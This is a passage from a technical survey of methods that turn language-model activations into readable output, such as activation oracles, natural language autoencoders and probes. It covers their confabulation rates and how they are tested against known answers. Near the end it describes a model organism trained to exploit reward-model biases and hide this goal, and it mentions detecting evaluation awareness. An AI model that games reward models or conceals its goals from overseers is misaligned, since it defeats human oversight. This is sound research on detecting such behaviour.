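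Large comparisons nevertheless favour latents over neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) built an open pipeline for writing and scoring labels and used it on autoencoders for two language models. Latents were much more interpretable than neurons by these scores. This held even when the researchers kept only the most active neurons for each input, so the difference wasn't only due to fewer latents being active at once.

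Legibility also doesn't remove ambiguity, since even an exact description of neuron 1 wouldn't show whether A or B had activated it. The curve detectors are a similar case. Fel and colleagues found that these neurons all read from a single continuous structure in the activations, along which curves vary smoothly. Each neuron's label is correct but describes only part of that structure, and several dimensions together give a more complete readout.

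Better scores also don't prove that latents are the units the model computes with. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* observes that a model's basic variables could fail to correspond to anything people find interpretable. In that case, selecting units that are easy to describe might lead researchers away from those variables.

Labels are less convenient in Fel and colleagues' approach because its units typically have two to four dimensions. To interpret a reading, someone has to name the unit, for example "curve", and also work out what each position within it means.

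## Translating activations into free text

A sparse autoencoder can be used to identify only the concepts it has latents for, and the results depend on how accurately those latents are labelled. Other methods turn an activation into words without a dictionary of units. The simplest multiply the activation by a matrix, and the most complex use a language model as the translator. A language model can write plausible text whether or not the activation supports it, so the main difficulty with these methods is working out how much of the text comes from the activation.

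The simplest method is the *logit lens*. It takes the residual-stream vector from an earlier layer, applies the model's final multiplication, which produces the token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works fairly well in late layers because each layer only adds to this vector. Earlier layers represent concepts along different directions, so the list often makes no sense there. The *tuned lens* adds a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that on problems with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to list the answer instead of the step.

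A model can also describe an activation in words. A researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder for the thing to be described, then replaces the placeholder's vector with an activation recorded from some other text, and the model completes the prompt. Models can do this to some extent without extra training, but training them for the task works much better, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

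### Asking questions about an activation

*LatentQA*, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Training requires correct answers to these questions, which can come from instructions in a conversation. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The answering model receives an activation from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to reply that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

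Early versions used narrow tasks for both training and testing. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026) used a broader mixture of tasks, including classification questions and predicting the text around an activation, and called the resulting models *activation oracles*. A user gives the oracle an activation from the target model and a question such as "What language is this text in?" In a demonstration by Anthropic, the target model had been trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers used an oracle to extract the word from the model's activations.

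Asking an oracle about one chosen property is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. Suppose an oracle answers yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" for 80% of the activations where this is true and 40% of those where it isn't. A yes has a Bayes factor of only 2. Suppose another method describes activations without being asked a question, and its descriptions mention Russian for 30% of the first group and 1% of the second. A mention is stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 30, even though this method misses 70% of the true cases.

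Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this problem in oracles they trained. Simple rewordings of a question moved evaluation scores by up to 10%. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which includes a possible explanation. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently gave an unrelated reason about making brand names memorable. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

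The publicly released oracles have similar weaknesses. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the ones for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks unlike their training. It reports that some answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when the questions required specifics. Many apparent successes also had a simpler explanation, *text inversion*. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation, so it can recover those tokens and paraphrase them. If a model has just written "let me check the last digit" and the oracle answers that the model is thinking about last digits, the answer is correct but adds nothing to the transcript. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own knowledge without using the activation.

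When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained models on two or three million examples of reproducing the preceding text, the resulting activation oracles ignored the question in one evaluation and tried to reproduce text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changes the training data to use text the target model wrote itself and questions that can't be answered by reconstructing the text. These changes reduced vagueness and invention in the oracles' answers by a modest but statistically significant amount.

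### Training a natural language autoencoder

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) does not need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train two language models together. One, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into text, and the other, the *reconstructor*, turns that text back into an activation. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

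The process for one activation is:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at a middle-to-late layer and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, which has the same architecture as the target, reads a fixed prompt asking for a description. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages.
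3. The reconstructor consists of the target's layers up to the one where the researchers recorded $h$. It reads only the explanation, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its last vector into a reconstruction $\hat h(z)$.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always predicting the average activation $\bar h$:

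$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For example, if the denominator of the FVE is 0.5 and the cosine similarity is 0.90 for every activation, the loss is 0.2 and the FVE is 0.6. If the cosine similarity rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.1 and the FVE rises to 0.8.

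An ordinary copy of the target model produces nonsense as a verbalizer, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start* on a summarisation task. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the features a model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists through later training.

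The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those with the lowest reconstruction error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from the warm start. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations, with the original activations as its targets. The evaluated NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

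In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line is about a man grabbing a carrot. At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the explanation of its activations repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the couplet with "rabbit". But the paper also notes that the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text.

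This method takes much more computation than a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A trained verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so reading the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why the explanations need not be true

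The loss does not compare the explanation with the facts. If the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every activation about rabbits and "rabbit" for every activation about mice, the reconstructor would learn to reverse the swap, and the loss would be just as low. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became increasingly garbled even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting finished explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Shortening the explanations or removing contradictory claims caused larger drops, but those edits also remove information. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found a similar result on one released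 NLA. When an unrelated model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's explanation.

These tests are good evidence against codes based on word choice or order. They wouldn't detect the swap of rabbits and mice, because a French translation would preserve it. More realistically, a verbalizer might name one particular king whenever a text concerns his dynasty. The claim is often false, but it helps the reconstructor identify the subject.

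Explanations generally became more informative as reconstruction error fell. The researchers tested whether a reader could use the explanations to recover facts already known from the setup, and scores on five such evaluations rose during training in three Claude models. Some gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86% on classification, so it already had most of this ability after the warm start. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations, so the scores are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

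NLAs can be more useful when researchers don't yet know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

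### Which claims to believe

A specific false claim in a text readout is a *confabulation*. To study these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had a smaller Claude model extract the claims it could check against each text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details such as names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the explanation named a historical source that the text never mentions.

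Claims that recurred across nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers generated explanations for each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims at the final token also appeared at earlier ones. However, neighbouring activations share nearly all their context, so a systematic mistake, such as always naming the same king, could recur too.

The reconstruction error was a weaker indicator of whether a claim was true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the error more than deleting a false one, but only on average. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false one, which fits the suspicion that related false claims help reconstruction.

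These results all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. The study gives no error rate for claims about what the model is planning or assuming, which are of most interest. The researchers recommend looking for themes in the explanations and confirming any conclusion by another method.

Outside tests have given less favourable results. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model used only the explanation to answer questions about the original text and to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another check compared each claim in the explanation with the original text. The table gives the results as percentages.

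| Target model | Questions answered | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of explanation they occupy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

One of the texts says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the wrong names (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell). This is enough to pick the right continuation from ten, but not to find out the performer's real name.

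The figures for unsupported claims can include true ones, because the text usually doesn't confirm even a correct statement about the model's own processing. Even so, a reader can't rely on an individual claim from one of these NLAs without checking it.

Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three open models and found that the explanations became more informative but less reliable as training progressed. To measure how specific the information was, they compared the right explanation with one for a closely related text, such as one in which Bob lends Alice a book instead of Alice lending Bob one. Early in training, the right explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio was between 3 and 11. In the same runs, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects rose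 with the FVE.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The two studies used different models and different definitions of a bad claim, so their results don't directly conflict, but neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate. Lek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which NLAs with different warm starts reconstructed activations about equally well, but some produced much less plausible explanations.

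### Changing what the training rewards

The usual loss can also fail to reward true statements. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two are opposites that average to zero, so the explanation leaves the best possible expected loss at 2.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), pointing right, and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5). Without an explanation, right and up are equally plausible. With the explanation "horizontal", right is much more plausible than up or left, so the explanation earns a reward.

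On the three open models, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72%, 78% to 61%, and 81% to 73%. The first figure in each pair is for an ordinary NLA that the same researchers trained. Scores for answering questions and identifying continuations changed by at most about one percentage point. The new loss still doesn't compare claims with the text.

Denamganaï tested another gap in the training, which doesn't check whether an explanation rules out a false alternative. He used the reconstructor to compare pairs of explanations, rating one as better if its reconstruction was closer to the actual activation. Correct explanations were rated better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They were rated better than copies with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, which isn't clearly better than guessing given the standard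 error of 6.7 points.

Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's original explanation as true. If this NLA resembles the ones in Lek and colleagues' table, that explanation was often false, and some comparisons were probably between an explanation with several errors and one with an additional error. The result still suggests that a single false claim has little effect on reconstruction, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that each claim is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also criticizes the reconstruction criterion.

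Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding accuracy directly. For 50 extra rounds at the end of training, a language-model grader rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially, but using the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague and heavily hedged. The reward also can't correct claims about the model's processing that the text neither confirms nor contradicts. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs, so this study isn't an independent test.

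They report a more encouraging result on information that a model can't readily put into words. Qwen3-8B had to estimate a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate reading NLA explanations of a few activations than reading the text itself. The information could therefore be decoded from the activations, though the verbalizer may have done some of the inference. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the same test would show little about a more capable model.

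Scores on every evaluation improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but two then fell while reconstruction kept improving. One of the two tested whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model answered without written working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that other content replaces such information because it contributes little to reconstruction. The choice of layer also mattered. For some models trained to keep a secret word, the NLA recovered the word more reliably from an early-layer activation than from one at the layer the NLA was trained on.

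### Which contents can become words

Gurnee and colleagues studied directly which parts of an activation a model can put into words. They began with the problem that limits the logit lens, that earlier layers use different directions from the last one. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's final vectors, at the same position and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

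The average covers positions $t$ and $t'$ in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, normalise the result, and apply the matrix the model uses to score tokens. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (0, 1), but the model's final scoring gives "spider" a high score for (1, 0). The logit lens applies that scoring directly to the middle-layer vector and gives it a score of 0. If the layers in between swap the two entries, $J_\ell$ does too, so applying it first raises the score to 1. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context and leaves a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. For example, if a direction makes a word more likely in half the prompts and equally less likely in the rest, its average effect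 is zero.

The lens can reveal intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order at successive layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

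Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation by a combination of usually no more than 25 of these directions and called the set of possible combinations the *J-space*. The part of an activation in this space never explained more than 10% of the variance, but it had a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The researchers built separate probes for the unspoken intermediate concepts in 90 prompts and divided each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted on 61% of the prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they also held the relevant J-space components fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 6%.

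Other tasks barely depend on the J-space. In the clearest experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions while it processed the question.

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
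| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Still "Yes" |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout in all four tasks, but changing the corresponding representation affected only the first two. The model must have used the passage's language to continue in Spanish, but it didn't depend on the representation the lens found. A readout can therefore name the right concept without identifying what the model uses for the task.

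A model can also use information that doesn't appear among the words the lens finds, so a concept's absence from a readout doesn't show that the model isn't using it. For example, the model can continue a passage with line breaks at about the right width, which requires keeping track of line length. During this task, no number appeared in the readout, and swapping the directions for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer.

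Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the *global workspace* in neuroscience, a proposed shared store that many brain processes can read. According to the theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters this store. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the study as developers of the theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but Gurnee and colleagues were still revising their report, partly in response to the pair's questions. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, a much narrower check than replicating the main experiments.

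The lens can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write, because its vocabulary contains only single tokens. It also selects directions by their effect on output, so those directions are almost certain to have some connection with what the model can report. The effects on unspoken reasoning are therefore stronger evidence for the workspace account than the effects on reports. For numbers, the researchers can't tell whether the model calculates outside the J-space or represents small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens.

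An NLA takes the whole activation as input and can produce phrases of any length, so it may recover information that the lens misses. But its warm start trains it to describe what someone would notice in a text, and its later training rewards only what helps reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. A model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

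## Testing readouts against known answers

The usual test of a readout is its accuracy on examples held out from training. This catches a probe that has memorised its training data but not one that has learned the wrong concept, because the held-out examples normally come from the same collection and contain the same coincidental correlations. Suppose two concepts are each present in half the examples and have a correlation of 0.9, so that they agree in 95% of the examples. A probe that detects only the second concept will appear to detect the first with 95% accuracy on held-out data, but its accuracy will fall to 50% on data where the two vary independently.

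A stronger test needs examples with known answers, on which a readout of the wrong thing would fail. Researchers can get such examples by assigning labels at random, writing texts with known properties, or building artificial activations out of known parts. When nobody knows the answer, as with a model's beliefs, they can only check whether the readout rises and falls when it should.

### Random labels and text-only classifiers

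A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if it gets little information from the model's activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the *control task* in 2019 to check for this. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so every "cat" might be class 3 and every "ran" class 7. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The probe can do this on held-out sentences too, because the same words recur there. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

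For example, suppose a linear probe for parts of speech scores 94% on the real task and 65% on the control task, while a small neural network scores 95% and 90%. The network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words, so its extra percentage point on the real task is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech in a form the linear probe misses.

Lee and colleagues report in their survey that some researchers think probe accuracy means little without a measure of the probe's complexity. But probes restricted to linear functions may miss structure that is present. The survey also describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

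A probe can be highly selective without having learned the intended concept. For example, a probe that detects pastures instead of horses could be highly selective because it would fail on random labels. Catching this mistake requires a control that can use the same shortcuts as the probe. For text, the simplest control is a classifier trained on the words alone, with the same training and test examples. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model has computed anything about the concept. Wu and Wei ran a word-counting classifier on 14 safety datasets and got AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00, so on the easiest datasets even perfect probe accuracy would be very little evidence that the model had computed the concept.

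A weak text classifier is best for testing whether individual words reveal the answer, because a strong language model could infer from the text nearly anything the target model could. For deciding whether activations are worth using in a monitor, the best text classifier the user can run is the better comparison. In both cases, the model may still have the concept even if the text classifier is as accurate as the readout.

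Matched pairs remove many shortcuts from the data, as does varying the concept and the suspected shortcut separately. For example, a probe for evaluation awareness might be trained on tests with numbered options and real requests in conversational wording. The four possible kinds of prompt are tests with numbered options, tests in conversational wording, real requests with numbered options, and real requests in conversational wording.

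| | Numbered options | Conversational wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test | In the training data | Left out |
| Real use | Left out | In the training data |

A probe that detects only numbered options has an AUROC of 1 on held-out examples of the two kinds in the training data, tests with numbered options and real requests without them. Its AUROC is 0 on the other two kinds, tests without numbered options and real requests with them, because it scores every real request above every test. A probe that detects tests would have an AUROC of 1 on both pairs.

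*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two set of prompts, along with rewritten versions, to partly control for format and genre. The linear probes for evaluation awareness responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks, and failed to generalise across free-form prompts, whatever their style. Models may still represent that someone is testing them, but probe accuracy on ordinary benchmark data isn't good evidence that they do.

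### Texts with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) fully controlled which concepts occurred together. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar that determines each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. By repeating some sentences more often than others, they could vary the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation.

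One test used a separate linear probe for each of 11 concept values, trained on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. When the concepts varied independently in the training data, each probe isolated its concept, detecting its own value almost perfectly and performing at chance on values of the other concepts. For instance, the probe for science could not detect positive sentiment.

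The probes' scores on the independent test sentences held steady as the correlation in the training data rose to about 0.5, then declined, with a sharp fall from a correlation of 0.9 onward. If two concepts are each present in half the examples, exactly one of them is present in 25% of examples at a correlation of 0.5, 5% at 0.9 and none at 1. A probe can learn to separate the two concepts only from these examples. Mueller and colleagues had so many sentences that even a small share gave the probes plenty of them. In a dataset of a few hundred examples, 5% might be ten or twenty, so a weaker correlation could lower the scores as much.

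The researchers also tested sparse autoencoders on these sentences by measuring how well the best single latent for each value correlated with the true answer. Probes did considerably better up to a correlation of 0.9, as expected, since they had training labels. One autoencoder, trained on differences between pairs of activations, performed about the same at every level of correlation.

Most latents were informative about only one concept, but information about each concept was spread over several latents. Classifiers generally improved little after about ten latents, though with the plain ReLU design they were still improving at 50. This is the feature splitting described earlier, in a case where the researchers knew the concepts.

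Judging by these correlations, changing one latent should affect only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the best latent for a value to five times its normal maximum and measuring the change in the log-odds of every value at the model's last layer. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the effect of the latent for value $i$ on value $j$, their score for how specific the effect is equals

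$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only values of the other concepts. With weakly correlated training data, the average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three autoencoder designs and the two models. At 0.25, the total effect on other concepts is four times the effect on the target. There are seven to nine other values, so the effect on each is roughly half as large as the intended one.

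Changing two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between latents didn't cause this spillover. Some of it may come from the size of the change, since five times the normal maximum moves the activations far from their usual range. Still, manipulating a latent that looks specific to one concept in ordinary text can change several concepts. The sentences were also much simpler than natural text, and with only four concepts, a readout had fewer chances to detect the wrong one.

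### Pictures with the background replaced

Natural data contain unintended correlations. The image probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could identify a concept with 74% accuracy even when their training data contained no examples of it. To measure how much ordinary probes relied on the surroundings, the researchers kept the object in each test picture and replaced the background with a random picture that didn't contain the concept. The results below are average accuracies, in per cent, for probes trained on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. Guessing would give 50%.

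| Probe | Original pictures | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 | 53.5 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Trained on object outlines, ignoring position | 72.8 | 60.7 |

Logistic regression lost most of its advantage over guessing. The probes in the last two rows were trained with outlines of the object in each training picture to reduce their reliance on the background. They were the least accurate on the original pictures and the most accurate on the altered ones, so choosing among these four by held-out accuracy would have ruled out the two that relied least on the background.

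Even the best of these probes got only 60.7%. Some of the drop probably comes from the alteration itself, because a horse pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unlike the pictures in the training data. But visualisations suggest that the probes also relied on the background. The logistic-regression probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there is a sign of an outdoor scene.

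More training data made logistic regression more accurate but did not improve the difference of means. Suppose 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass. The one exception hardly changes the average, so the difference of means still includes grass. Logistic regression's loss function heavily penalizes a confident mistake on the exception, so training can adjust the weights to avoid it. The difference of means is attractive because it works with few examples, but a few counterexamples won't correct this kind of error.

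### Activations built from known features

No one knows the full set of features in a language model, so to measure how many features an autoencoder finds, researchers have to build the activations themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide which are active in each example, and add the active ones together. They can then compare what the autoencoder learned with what they put in.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They matched each autoencoder to the data by giving it 3,200 latents and setting it to use about 20 at once. Researchers working with a real model don't know these numbers in advance.

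When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For one of them, BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to find the features. In a second experiment, some features were thousands of times more common than others, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

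An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions, partly because it has many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. That direction alone explains about 12% of the activation's squared length, and the autoencoder can add 19 more. It can also adjust its directions to fit the activations in general without matching any true feature. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents correspond to features, even though it is what training optimises for.

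The ranking of the designs depends on how researchers build the data. TopK was the best of the four designs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, but in Choi and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, it recovered far fewer directions than the plain ReLU design when the data contained many. Korznikov and colleagues' features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to one of 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be active at a time. Similarly, a golden retriever has to be a dog, and an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Other features tend to occur together. The researchers recommend testing autoencoders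 with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they think a language model always has more features than the autoencoder has latents.

None of the five designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested was perfect. The *Matryoshka* design, which trains nested groups of latents so that the first few have to reconstruct the activation on their own, matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. *Matching pursuit* selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed activations well but matched the true features poorly. They say it exploits the small overlaps between directions to reduce the error without learning the true features. Choi and colleagues' method also searches for the best latents for each activation, but it recovered nearly all the directions in their artificial data. It may have done better because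 it penalises similar directions that are active together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its artificial activations are built as sums of directions, as autoencoders assume, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because real activations may contain circles and other structures that the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark does reproduce several patterns seen in language models, including the Matryoshka design's combination of poor reconstruction and good latents.

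Researchers can also use artificial data to check the tests they apply to autoencoders for real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes training autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and checking whether their scores on standard tests correlate with their true quality. One measure of true quality compares directions. The other, F1, combines the share of a latent's firings that occur when its feature is active with the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and it is low if either share is low. The latent from the earlier example, which was right on 40 of the 44 texts where it fired but missed 60 of the 100 that contained the concept, has an F1 of 0.56.

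### Random directions in a real model

On a real model, researchers can't count the features an autoencoder has recovered, but they can check whether it does better than one that couldn't have learned them. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part fixed or restricted:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, the directions stay at their random starting values.
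- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the *frozen encoder* version, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder are learned.

These versions did nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on four standard tests. In each test a higher score is better.

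| Test | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on labelled units. A language model can write a label that predicts when a latent fires even if the latent's direction is partly or wholly random. One likely reason is that texts on similar subjects tend to have similar activations, so the few texts that score highest along a random direction may well share something that a label can describe. The label would then be accurate even if the latent were not one of the features of the model being studied.

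The soft-frozen baseline is less extreme than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value. With more than 70,000 latents, that leaves plenty of room for learning. So these results don't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the standard scores aren't enough to show that these autoencoders have learned meaningful features. A new autoencoder needs to beat these baselines by a clear margin before its scores are good evidence that it has learned such features.

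### A model with a planted secret

Researchers can also build a known answer into a language model. The Othello model described earlier is partly such a test, because the moves determine the board position exactly. But the researchers knew only the position, and had to find out how the model represented it.

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the errors of *reward models*, which score a model's replies during training, and to conceal this. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe.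 As the NLA's training progressed, its explanations generally mentioned reward-model biases more often, and they sometimes named the Oxford study. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but not reward models.

The NLA's own training texts included nothing about the study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's weights therefore contained implicit knowledge of the documents. When an explanation names the study, the name could come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. A useful control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from the original Haiku 3.5. If it still named the study, the mention would not be evidence of what the activation contained.

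### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

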